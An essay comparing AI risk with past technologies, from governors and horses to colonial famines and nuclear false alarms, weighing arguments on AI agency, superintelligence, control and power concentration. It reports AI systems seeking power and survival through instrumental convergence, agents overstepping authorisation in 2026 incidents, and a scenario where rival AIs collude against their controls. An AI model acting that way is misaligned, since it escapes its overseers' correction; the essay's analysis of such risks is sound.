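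A few old machines had a goal in a limited sense. Watt's later engines had a governor, a pair of spinning balls that partly closed the steam valve whenever the engine ran too fast. This kept the speed steady, but adjusting the valve was all the governor could do. An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself, can split a task into steps, detect when one fails and try another. Today's agents still rely on people for chips, electricity and nearly all their instructions, so the claim that AI is unlike any earlier technology is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet.

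Having its own goals and being able to operate without people are also separate dangers, and only an AI with both properties could push humanity as a whole aside. If it had its own goals but depended on human staff, it would have to keep them cooperative. If it replaced the staff but obeyed its owners, the owners would still be in charge.

### Agents that outcompete people

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the basic worry about advanced AI the gorilla problem. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he observed that the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, and that gorillas now survive at our discretion. People endanger gorillas without bearing them any ill will, because they want timber, minerals and farmland in the same places and are much better than gorillas at getting what they want.

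In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) gives the usual reason an AI would seek things that people need. If developers give an AI a goal and let it set subgoals, it may start to accumulate money and power, even if nobody mentioned either, because they are useful for almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. It also applies to survival, because a system cannot finish its task after its operators have switched it off.

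In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that everyone would die if anyone used methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. Engineers do not write a modern AI's goals by hand. They adjust billions of numbers until the system scores well in training, and it may end up pursuing something that was only correlated with high scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who liked energy-rich food, though people later invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. They expect that a superintelligence would turn the world's resources to some equally unintended end.

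The argument depends mostly on the step about goals, because a large gap in ability does not always harm the weaker side. Dogs have flourished among humans because people like having them around. Gorillas had no say in what humans would want, whereas developers can test AI systems and discard those that behave badly. How much this helps depends on whether tests reveal a system's goals. The hacking incidents of 2026, in which AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorised, are evidence that testing misses some problems. They are weaker evidence that AI will have lasting aims of its own, since an agent can overstep while trying to complete a task that someone gave it.

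### Superintelligence and control

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI like a separate species. They think nobody can rank species on a single scale of intelligence, and that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters. In their view, humans gained power mainly through tools, and AI is another tool. The Spanish conquest of Hispaniola partly supports them, because the Spanish were no more intelligent than the Taíno but had better ships and weapons. But their argument offers little reassurance if an AI could invent better tools than people can.

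The AI Futures Project answers the point about measurement with a parody, a 2017 paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues used the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person, even though size also has several dimensions and a long, thin snake may be larger or smaller than a person depending on which one you measure. Likewise, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even if it may be pointless to ask whether he was cleverer than Einstein. This is a good reply to the charge that superintelligence is meaningless, though it does not show that anyone can build a superintelligence.

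Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion rest on the idea that trained people are already close to the limit, because some events are so random that even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong. AI Futures replies that forecasters keep surpassing the apparent limit. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began the research that identified "superforecasters", who did better than professional pundits, and later methods of combining many forecasts did better still. An observer in 1980 could easily have mistaken the pundits for the best possible forecasters. AI Futures concedes that forecasting may be one of the fields with the least room for improvement.

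According to the Forecasting Research Institute, language models now forecast better than the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters, whom they would match around mid-2027 if progress continued in a straight line. In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 won most of the online debates that had a clear winner when it was given a few facts about its human opponent. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, however, is about persuading people to act against their own interests, which is harder than changing their opinions in a debate. So neither prediction has clearly failed, but the forecasting gap between language models and superforecasters is shrinking.

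AI Futures predicts that even if superintelligence is impossible, AI systems will be as able as the brightest humans, work many times faster, and be available in as many copies as their owners can run. No chess champion or general could ever be copied or sped up in this way. A government facing thousands of copies of a brilliant strategist would have a problem even if no single copy were better than the government's best adviser.

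The two sides' views on control overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training models to behave well reduces harmful answers and deters casual misuse. But a model that drafts an email often cannot tell whether the sender is a fraudster, so they would rather strengthen recipients' defences, such as spam filters and browser warnings. AI Futures also supports controls, and in its *AI 2027* scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better.

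AI Futures doubts that these controls would hold against a much more capable opponent. It likens the problem to guarding against a foreign intelligence service rather than ordinary criminals. A good password stops most thieves, but a state agency can send someone to tamper with the phone. Organisations that face such opponents also vet the loyalty of their own staff, and AI Futures thinks developers will likewise have to make sure that an AI doesn't want to defeat its controls. Using AI for defence makes the problem worse if that AI is disloyal too. In the worst version of the group's scenario, the American and Chinese systems are told to guard against each other but make a deal instead.

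The example of espionage supports both sides, though. Intelligence agencies vet their employees, but because vetting sometimes fails, they also limit each employee's access to what the job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor want to apply the same principle to AI. AI Futures itself says that such controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed fairly weak and did not act as an agent. The two sides therefore disagree less about which precautions are sensible than about how capable the systems will become and how much freedom people will give them.

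### Working horses and the value of human labour

An AI that followed every instruction could still make most people's work worthless. Carvalho describes the Industrial Revolution as a move up a cognitive ladder. Machines took over manual tasks that people did not do especially well, and people moved to tasks that needed intelligence. If machines take over those tasks as well, there may be no further tasks for people to move to.

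The ladder is a simplification. Carvalho's own figures show that farming's share of male employment in Britain fell from 61 to 29 per cent between 1700 and 1840, while industry's rose from 19 to 47 per cent. Much of the new industrial work was at least as manual as ploughing. Still, mental work did become more valuable in the long run, and it is hard to name a third human ability, besides strength and thought, that could support billions of workers in the same way.

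The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in 1983 that human workers might be displaced as horses were. Horses are a useful case because two kinds of engine affected them in opposite ways. Watt popularised the unit "horsepower" to sell steam engines as replacements for horses, as DeLong notes, but the number of horses grew throughout the age of steam.

| | Early steam age | Near the peak | After the petrol engine |
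|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Just over 1 million (1811) | More than 3 million (1901) | 1.9 million (1924), 1.2 million (1934) |
| United States, including mules | About 3.5 million (1840) | More than 21 million (1900) | 3 million (1960) |

The British figures for 1811 and 1901 come from the National Army Museum's *Horse power in the First World War*, and the later ones from a census reported in the Ashburton Guardian's *Fewer Horses* (1935). The American figures come from *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, a 2015 article by Brynjolfsson and McAfee. American numbers kept rising for a while after 1900. Farms alone had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. The First World War probably explains part of Britain's decline before 1924, but it cannot explain the loss of another third in the following decade.

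Steam engines were too heavy and expensive for most short journeys. A railway could carry coal across the country, but horses still had to haul it from the station, so more trains meant more work for them. The petrol engine could also make the short journeys. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, explains that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that this wage no longer covered its feed.

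Suppose keeping a horse cost £30 a year and a lorry could do the same work for £20. No carter would pay more than £20 for the horse's work, so its owner would lose at least £10 a year by keeping it. Greater demand for transport would make no difference, because carters could meet it by buying more lorries. Feed was a serious expense. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that between 1880 and 1920 American draught animals ate the output of more than a quarter of all harvested cropland.

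The same reasoning implies a ceiling on human wages. If an AI could do an hour of bookkeeping for 50 pence, an equally good bookkeeper could not charge more. Economists usually answer that people would move to whatever work AI did least well compared with its other uses. That is right as long as AI is scarce, because the owners of limited chips and electricity would use them for the most valuable work and hire people for the rest. Scarcity protects wages less as the supply of machines grows, and nothing guarantees that the resulting wage would cover food and rent.

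The number of working horses grew through the nineteenth century even as new machines spread, then fell in the twentieth once motor vehicles and tractors could do their work. So the fact that people kept their jobs through steam, electricity and computing is weak evidence about what would happen if a machine could do everything they do. But the decline of working horses does not show that anyone will build such a machine.

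Brynjolfsson and McAfee think the comparison between workers and horses fails in several ways. One is that people sometimes want other people, for instance as teachers, coaches or actors. Horses had a version of this advantage, since people still wanted to watch them race. While the total number of British horses fell by a third between 1924 and 1934, the number of thoroughbreds rose slightly, from 16,990 to 17,423. But thoroughbreds were only about 1 per cent of British horses, so this kind of demand can last without employing many. The share of people employed this way would surely be larger, since care and teaching are already big industries.

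People can also own the machines that replace them. A worker with shares in a robot company might live well without a wage. But ownership is very unequal. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite an estimate that the richest 1 per cent held 48 per cent of the world's wealth in 2014, and the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population usually owns about 5 per cent or less. Governments could spread ownership more widely. Alaska, for example, puts part of its oil revenue into a fund that paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. Voters had approved the fund by two to one.

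As that vote suggests, people also differ from horses in having political power. They can vote for a share of the machines' output or for limits on their use, and if that fails they can revolt. Horses also had no control over their own numbers, because their owners decided how many to breed and keep. Mass unemployment would therefore not make the human population shrink as the horse population did unless people also lost the ability to protect themselves. Brynjolfsson himself later became more worried about this, warning of a "Turing Trap" in which wealth and power become so concentrated that people without power have no way to improve their position (Brynjolfsson, 2022).

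### How replacing labour could concentrate power

Carvalho's paper explains how that might happen. He asks who would control the people who control AI, leaving aside the danger that AI escapes human control. He presents the scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to deserve attention.

In this scenario, governments that badly want growth and fear falling behind their rivals give AI companies lighter rules and special legal treatment. Because one AI system can do many kinds of work and reach customers anywhere, a few companies could come to control much of the world's mental labour. They use their advantage to buy up firms in industries such as energy and logistics. AI also matters for national security, so these companies partly merge with the state. Such a company could then punish a country or competitor by cutting off its access to AI, much as a national strike can paralyse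 an economy.

Next, those in charge stop needing other people to work and fight for them. Carvalho argues that the Industrial Revolution avoided catastrophe partly because countries introduced universal suffrage and the welfare state. But they did so when workers could strike and armies depended on conscripts. If AI and robots did the work and the fighting, the powerful would have less reason to pay for schools or a basic income. In one of his examples, new weapons instead made ordinary people more useful to the state. Japan's samurai lost their position in the nineteenth century when conscripted peasants with modern rifles could defeat them.

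Carvalho also fears that people would stop learning skills once machines were better at them, making workers still easier to replace. His evidence is mixed. After a computer beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, human players studied its moves and improved, and in 2023 one of them beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses. But people who play Go for pleasure may behave differently from people who need a skill to earn a living.

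The first part of this account depends on AI remaining expensive and hard to copy. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the leaders counts against a lasting monopoly. As Carvalho points out, mutual dependence could be lost without a monopoly. But that would require capable robots as well as clever software, because the work of soldiers and builders is partly physical.

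Oil is a rough test of whether governments gain power over people when they need them less, because a government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy, yet Norway discovered oil and remained a democracy. Strong institutions may therefore survive citizens' loss of economic leverage if they are in place beforehand. This supports Carvalho's proposals to act early. He would use competition law to limit economic control as well as to protect consumers, choose some legislators by lot, and help other advanced countries build their own AI.

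In 2026 the American Department of War declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute was an early example of how the interests of companies and states can collide, which complicates Carvalho's picture of the two merging. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, expects AI systems to make up 99 per cent of the workforce in the army, government and business within 20 years, and asks who they will answer to. His figure is a guess, but the question matters even if the figure is wrong.

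People who find superintelligence implausible can still take this danger seriously. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, says AI's problems are widespread and multiplying, but denies that any of them involves "a digital demon that kills us all". Carvalho's worst case could nevertheless end in mass death, because a small elite might let people die once it no longer needed them. Carvalho thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies.

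### Nuclear weapons or factories

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Masoud Makrehchi compares AI with nuclear technology when he discusses risk, because both have peaceful and destructive uses and some failures would be irreversible. For economic change he prefers a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, in which machines made goods cheaper but often displaced workers before the benefits spread. Using separate comparisons is sensible, because nuclear weapons changed ordinary work very little and power looms posed no risk of mass destruction.

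Makrehchi also says that no past change was a true singularity, because institutions eventually absorbed every shock. One of his cases is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of crops, animals, people and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492. European states and markets absorbed it, but Taíno society on Hispaniola did not survive. He suggests ways to tell whether AI is departing from the past pattern, such as checking whether systems materially improve their own training without human oversight, or whether harm grows faster than audits can reduce it. These are reasonable things to watch, but he sets no thresholds, so two observers could disagree about the same evidence.

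Other writers choose the nuclear comparison for similar reasons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses it because the dangers are comparable in scale and AI researchers already have some intuition for nuclear deterrence. The paper accepts that no analogy fits completely. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the writers often chose the analogy because they saw no better precedent for a technology that might threaten the whole world.

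AI differs most from nuclear weapons in how it spreads. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large plants that inspectors can find, whereas a trained AI model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Some of the works Hatz reviewed propose controlling advanced chips as governments control uranium. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and controlling them does much less good once someone has released a finished model. Private companies also lead AI development, while governments built the first bombs. And the bombing of Hiroshima made the effects of a nuclear weapon clear, but experts still disagree about the dangers of AI.

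Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails. It helps to learn that nuclear-style inspections would not work for software, and writers can adapt concepts from nuclear strategy. One example is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the idea that rival states might not race to build superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's project. This argument supports using the comparison to think about policy, but not using the nuclear record, with its false alarms, to estimate probabilities for AI.

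The nuclear comparison also has a gap that matters particularly to people who worry about AI agency. A warhead never decides to launch itself, and deterrence works by threatening leaders who want to survive. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is likewise meant to deter human governments. The comparison can therefore describe a race between states to build AI and convey how bad the outcome could be, but it does little to explain how a system pursuing its own goals would bring that outcome about.

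Brianna Rosen, who runs a programme on cyber policy at Oxford and once worked for the White House National Security Council, said in a 2026 talk that past technological revolutions are poor guides to AI's speed and scale. In the words of Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, which reports the talk, comparisons with the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and the internet give "a false sense of security", because people feel they already know how to handle a big new technology. Rosen said that leading experts disagree even about whether anyone can make AI agents reliably follow human intentions. She also complained that governments know too little about the most advanced systems, including those companies have not released.

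The reassurance Rosen objects to remains popular. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a November 2026 commentary on the Cato Institute's website, Schlott (2026) called history a helpful guide and concluded from it that technology makes lives better. It is hard to dispute that this has been true for the average person over two centuries, but Rosen argues that it doesn't show people can control the next technology. Governments learned to make boilers and factories safer partly by inspecting them after accidents. They cannot do the same for a system they do not know exists, or after a failure that allows no second attempt.

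But if AI is too different from steam engines for their history to be reassuring, comparisons with gorillas and horses may also be too loose to justify alarm. These comparisons can show how AI might cause harm, but estimating the probability of harm would require evidence about AI systems themselves, including what goals they acquire in training and what share of human work they can do.

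## Whether earlier technologies have been catastrophic

Much of the reassurance people take from history comes from predicted disasters that never happened. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, toxic pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the dangers people expected to destroy civilisation, and points out that civilisation is still here. Civilisation as a whole has survived, but a list of failed predictions leaves out the disasters nobody predicted. The worst of these began in the Americas in 1492, long before fears of a technological apocalypse became common.

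It is also hard to decide when to blame a technology. The historian Niall Ferguson told Mounk, in *Disaster is Political*, that even earthquakes and eruptions kill on a large scale only because of human decisions, such as building a city beside a volcano. He was extending the economist Amartya Sen's observation that famines are man-made. If Ferguson is right, no technology is ever the sole cause of a disaster, and a rule that counted only sole causes would never blame any technology. A fairer test is how many fewer people would have suffered without the technology, although that number can't be observed.

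### Farming and the evidence of skeletons

Archaeologists judge the health of early farmers mainly from their skeletons. Hunger or illness in childhood slows growth and leaves grooves in tooth enamel, and anaemia can leave pits in the skull. In 1984 Mark Cohen and George Armelagos published *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, a collection of regional studies that compared skeletons from before and after people took up farming. Most of the studies found that health got worse. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, enamel defects rose by almost half after people turned to intensive maize farming, and signs of anaemia became about four times as common.

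Farmers ate fewer kinds of food than hunter-gatherers did, and a failed harvest could leave them with very little. They also lived close to their waste, their animals and one another, so infections spread more easily.

The bones are hard to interpret. In 1992 James Wood and colleagues described the osteological paradox. Suppose two children catch the same disease. One dies within a week, before the illness can mark the skeleton, and the other recovers but grows up with damaged teeth. An archaeologist would find signs of disease only on the child who survived. Ages at death are misleading too, because a growing population has more children and therefore buries more of them, even if each child's chance of surviving has not changed.

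Height avoids some of these problems, though it also depends on genes. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues combined bone measurements with DNA from 167 ancient Europeans. After adjusting for genetic differences, they found that early farmers were about 4 centimetres shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them, and that people grew taller again over the following millennia. This is fairly good evidence that the first European farmers were less healthy, although the study covers only one continent and its range of uncertainty is wide.

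Nobody can say how many deaths farming caused, but the world's population rose from several million to perhaps 200 or 300 million by AD 1, partly because women who could feed infants on cereals had children closer together. Farming therefore does not count as a catastrophe under any test based on deaths. Thousands of years of poorer health might count as comparable damage, but showing this would require a much firmer account of how hunter-gatherers lived. The clearest harm came much later, when diseases that had developed among farm animals and the people who kept them crossed the Atlantic.

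### Ocean-going ships and the Americas after 1492

The three-masted ship brought the populations of Europe and the Americas into regular contact after some 13,000 years apart. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (2019), Koch, Brierley and colleagues combined 119 published regional estimates and concluded that 60.5 million people lived in the Americas in 1492. By 1600, about 6 million were left. The difference of 54.5 million is the net fall in population, not the number of deaths, since people were also being born and dying of old age throughout the century. In The World's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (2019), the same team gave a figure of 56 million and called the Great Dying the largest human mortality event relative to world population.

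Disease caused most of the deaths. A smallpox epidemic in 1520 killed between 30 and 50 per cent of the people of Mexico, and those who survived smallpox could still die of measles or influenza. Koch and colleagues list at least eight major diseases. If each one killed 30 per cent of the people who had survived the earlier ones, fewer than 6 per cent would be left ($0.7^8 \approx 0.058$). So a population could fall by 90 per cent without any one disease being unusually lethal.

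Whether the toll reached a tenth of humanity depends on how many people there were to begin with. About 420 million people lived outside the Americas in 1500, on a common estimate. If $N$ is the population of the Americas in millions and 90 per cent of it disappeared, the loss reaches a tenth of humanity when

$$0.9N \geq 0.1(420 + N)$$

which means that $N$ must be at least 52.5 million. The central estimate passes this test, though not by much.

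| People in the Americas in 1492 | Fall by 1600 | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 22.5 million | 5% |
| 44.8 million | 39.0 million | 8% |
| 60.5 million | 54.5 million | 11% |
| 78.2 million | 72.4 million | 15% |
| 135 million | 121.5 million | 22% |

The three middle rows use Koch and colleagues' best estimate and the range containing the middle half of their results. The outer rows assume the same 90 per cent loss but use a range that the blog Statistical Modeling extended from theirs to cover 95 per cent of the possibilities.

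Even the wider range may be too narrow. Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* objects that Koch and colleagues included every earlier estimate without judging its quality, so their central figure summarizes scholars' guesses. The guesses for central Mexico alone range from 2.2 million to 52 million. They are probably too high on average, because later counts of survivors set a rough minimum but nothing sets a maximum. Book and Sword also cites a DNA study that found the population fell by only about half, but doubts that the study's model fits the other evidence. With a loss of half, the Americas would have needed a starting population of 105 million for the toll to reach a tenth of humanity.

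In some places the Indigenous population began to decline before Columbus. The Desert Research Institute's *New Study Traces Indigenous Population Shifts in North America Before Europeans* describes declines in what is now the continental United States both before and after contact. This makes little difference to the total, because most people in the Americas lived further south.

It is harder to tell how much ships, germs and conquerors each contributed to the deaths. Smallpox would probably have crossed the ocean even if every European had come to trade peacefully, and nobody at the time could have stopped it. But the conquerors forced people to move and work, crops failed when too few healthy people remained to tend them, and the sick often had no one to nurse them. Koch and colleagues think this disruption made the epidemics deadlier. Nobody knows how many people would have survived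 under kinder rule.

Norse sailors had reached Newfoundland about five centuries earlier without starting any epidemic that historians know of. The danger came from frequent voyages by large crews, which the three-masted ship made practical. It is therefore reasonable to call the ship a necessary cause of the collapse, which was probably a global catastrophe by the threshold of a tenth. But the collapse took about a century, so it would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's requirement that the deaths occur within five years.

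Ocean-going sailing ships carried the Atlantic slave trade. About 12.5 million Africans were forced aboard between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, and roughly 1.8 million of them died at sea. Many more died on the way to the African coast or on plantations. Better ships made the trade possible on this scale, but slave traders and planters chose to run it.

### Wages during the Industrial Revolution

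Early British industry caused no comparable death toll, but historians debate whether it made workers poorer. In a 2009 article, Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 37 per cent between 1800 and 1840, while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. In Allen's account, the shortage of capital that slowed the spread of steam also let factory owners take most of the gains, and wages began to rise with output only after the shortage eased.

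Crafts denies that the period is a template for a general-purpose technology doing major harm to workers' living standards. In a separate paper on wages, he accepts that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output but finds that labour's share of national income barely changed. Both can be true because workers did not buy the same things they made. If wages, food prices and rents all rise by 10 per cent while the price of factory goods falls by 10 per cent, wages measured in factory goods rise by 22 per cent. The employer is then paying much more for labour relative to the price of factory goods, but a worker who spends everything on food and rent is no better off.

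Crafts blames slow technological progress for much of the slow growth in wages, which would mean the problem was too little new technology rather than too much. His estimates also suggest that steam was not the main cause, since it added almost nothing to productivity before 1830. Britain's population roughly doubled in the first half of the nineteenth century, and feeding it would have been difficult with or without steam engines. Allen's account is still a useful warning that owners can take most of the gains for a generation, even if steam was not the cause.

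Averages also hide the people who lost most. Paul Ormerod, in *Warnings on AI from the Industrial Revolution*, describes the handloom weavers, who prospered when spinning machines made yarn cheap and then fell into terrible poverty when power looms arrived. He says their distress fed years of unrest, including the 1819 mass meeting in Manchester at which soldiers killed members of the crowd, and that recovery took at least a couple of decades. But weavers' earnings had already more than halved between 1806 and 1820, and in 1820 Britain still had only about 14,000 power looms, compared with well over 200,000 handlooms. Earnings first fell because too many people had entered an easily learned trade, which power looms later wiped out.

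According to City Journal's *Why We Shouldn’t Panic About AI*, cheap cloth let many more people afford decent clothing, and the textile industry eventually employed far more people than before. This is true, but the new jobs often went to women and children in factories rather than to the men whose trade had disappeared.

Factory towns were also deadly. The statistician William Farr calculated that in 1841 a child born in Liverpool could expect to live 26 years, compared with 45 in rural Surrey. Most of the difference came from crowding, sewage and dirty water, and engineers knew how to improve these conditions long before town councils paid for the work.

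### Cotton, gunboats and famine

British mills created enormous demand for cotton, and enslaved people in the American South grew most of it. The number of people enslaved in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Slaveholders and traders moved roughly a million of them from the older states to the cotton states, often breaking up families. First the cotton gin, which removed the seeds from the fibre, and then the mills made slavery more profitable. But many early mills ran on water power rather than steam, and slavery was much older than the gin or the mills. American law and the interests of slaveholders kept it going. The mills could get their cotton without slavery, since American farmers were growing more by about 1880 than before the Civil War.

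Steam also made conquest easier. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), Daniel Headrick explained that sailing ships had let Europeans dominate coasts but seldom the land behind them, because the ships could not reliably travel upriver. In 1842 steamers helped a British fleet up the Yangtze to the Grand Canal, where it could cut off grain shipments to Beijing, and the Chinese government soon made peace. Europeans and their descendants controlled about 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 per cent in 1914. Headrick did not think steam explained why Europeans wanted this land, and he also credited other tools, including quinine, which protected soldiers from malaria.

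The deadliest example may be the Congo, where the agents of King Leopold II of Belgium used river steamers to move troops and collect ivory and rubber. Some estimates of the fall in population between 1885 and 1908 reach 10 million, or about 0.6 per cent of humanity. There was no census before the 1920s, so the figure is little better than a guess. Forced labour, killings, hunger and sleeping sickness contributed to the decline.

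Historians disagree more sharply about railways and famine in India. In *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001), Mike Davis collected estimates that between 12 and 29 million Indians died in the famines of 1876–79 and 1896–1902. He argued that merchants used the new railways to move grain from districts with failing harvests to places where prices were higher, and that India kept exporting grain to Britain while people starved. The British authorities refused to control prices and gave very small rations to people employed on relief projects.

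The economist Dave Donaldson, working with Robin Burgess, reached a much more favourable verdict after examining how Indian districts coped with poor rains as the railways spread between 1861 and 1930. After a railway arrived, a drought raised local food prices less and killed fewer people, because trains can bring grain in as well as take it out. Imported grain keeps prices down, so a farmer whose crop fails loses more income, but he and his neighbours also pay less for food.

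The statistical evidence is a better guide than Davis's to the railways' average effect, because it compares many districts over several decades, but it does not show that railways helped in every famine. Grain goes to people who can pay for it, so when a drought leaves labourers without work, trains may carry food past them to richer buyers. Whether the labourers can eat then depends largely on whether the government gives them money or food. Failures of colonial policy seem more to blame for the famines than railways do, though railways sometimes made the famines worse. Even if railways had caused every famine death in India, those deaths would amount to about 1 to 2 per cent of the world's population.

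### Mass war, smoke and a warming climate

Railways allowed governments to fight with armies of millions. An army that lives off the land has to keep moving or go hungry, but trains could keep an army fed in one place for years. In August 1914, Germany used about 11,000 trains to move more than two million soldiers to its borders in roughly two weeks. The First World War killed roughly 15 to 20 million people, about 1 per cent of humanity. Rigid railway timetables may have left less time for diplomacy, though trains did not give any government a reason to fight.

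Steam transport probably did more harm by spreading the 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 1 to 5 per cent of humanity. Samoa shows how much the response mattered. In November 1918 a steamship from New Zealand brought the disease to Western Samoa, where officials let passengers ashore, and more than a fifth of the population died. In neighbouring American Samoa the governor imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody died of influenza.

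Coal caused harm much more slowly. Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon estimated that industrial coal smoke accounted for about a third of the extra mortality in British towns in the 1850s. A 2023 study by Jos Lelieveld and colleagues attributed about 5 million deaths a year worldwide to air pollution from fossil fuels. At that rate, deaths would reach ten million in two years, but a tenth of today's population only after about 160 years. Pollution usually shortens lives by years rather than decades, and the same fuels heat homes and run hospitals. A threshold designed for sudden events is therefore a poor measure of this kind of harm.

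Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere much longer than smoke. Coal has released more of it than any other fuel, and coal-fired power stations still boil water to drive steam turbines. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialization to more than 420. Forests that grew over abandoned fields in the Americas after 1492 lowered the concentration by about 5 parts per million, according to The World. That is equivalent to only about three years of current fossil fuel emissions.

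Climate change should not yet count as a danger survived, although Palladium includes it among the apocalypses that have not happened. Warming is still under way, and the full effect of past emissions has yet to arrive. The World Health Organization has projected about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from heat, malnutrition, malaria and diarrhoea. That is far below the threshold for a global catastrophe, but the projection leaves out war and the collapse of harvests in several regions at once. Luke Kemp and colleagues complained in 2022 that researchers had hardly studied such outcomes.

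### Chips, missiles and false alarms

Semiconductors have not killed on anything like this scale, but they guide the weapons that could. The chips in the Minuteman II missile made it possible to fit a more capable computer into a small space, and later guidance systems became far more accurate. A rough measure of a warhead's power to destroy a hardened target, such as an underground missile silo, is

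$$K = \frac{Y^{2/3}}{C^2}$$

where $Y$ is the explosive yield and $C$ is the typical distance by which the warhead misses. Halving the miss distance multiplies $K$ by four. To get the same improvement from a bigger bomb, engineers would have to make the bomb eight times as powerful.

Accurate missiles allowed the United States to replace some enormous bombs with smaller ones, but they also put an enemy's silos at risk. This gave leaders a reason to launch on warning, before an attack could destroy their missiles. Leaders would have only minutes to decide whether the warning was real.

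On 3 June 1980 a failed computer chip caused a false warning of a missile attack on the United States. Screens at the American bomber command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the country, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines, and a flying command post took off from Hawaii. But screens in different command centres disagreed, and the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Officers called off the alert within minutes. The same thing happened three days later.

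Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a communications device at the headquarters of the North American air defence command. The device constantly sent test messages that gave the number of incoming missiles as zero, and the failing chip changed some of the zeros to twos. The computer scientist Alan Borning later criticised the system's designers for leaving out standard checks that would have caught the errors. Electronics also helped to prevent a disaster, since officers could check the screens against data from the satellites and radars.

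Most of the other famous alarms had different causes. In November 1979 a training exercise appeared on live American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm because he thought a real attack would be larger. In 1995 Russian radar operators briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a submarine-launched missile. One of the most dangerous moments, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, involved no faulty machine. The captain of a Soviet submarine under American depth charges reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

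The only nuclear attacks so far, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, killed between about 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year, which was less than 0.01 per cent of humanity. But Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other scientists doubt that so much soot would rise high enough to have this effect. Even a toll one-sixth as large would pass the threshold of a tenth of humanity.

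### The gains

Life has become much better since 1800. Global life expectancy has risen from about 30 years to about 73, and the share of children who die before the age of five has fallen from more than 40 per cent to less than 4 per cent. The world's population has grown from about one billion to more than eight billion. Income per person, after adjusting for prices, is about 14 times what it was in 1820.

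This is the strongest support for the view, held by Schlott and other optimists, that technology makes lives better. City Journal adds that steam-powered machines, electronics and computers each created more jobs than they destroyed. The long-run record on both points is good, but Project Syndicate's *Will the AI Revolution Lead to Greater Prosperity?* notes that technological advances have rarely raised living standards immediately and have often caused profound disruption.

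Optimists also need to use the same standard when they credit technology and when they blame it. Much of the increase in life expectancy came from sewers, clean water, vaccines and public health laws, so institutions deserve a large share of the credit. Someone who does not blame steam power for the famines in India, because colonial officials made the decisions, cannot consistently credit it with the whole fall in child mortality. Pessimists are just as inconsistent if they blame technology for every death in a colonial war but credit only reformers with clean water.

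Later gains also do not cancel earlier losses. Someone alive today is almost certainly better off than an ancestor in 1492, but that does not make up for what happened to the Taíno. The average person's life can improve over five centuries even if a tenth of humanity dies during one of them, as may have happened.

### Ferguson's familiar disasters

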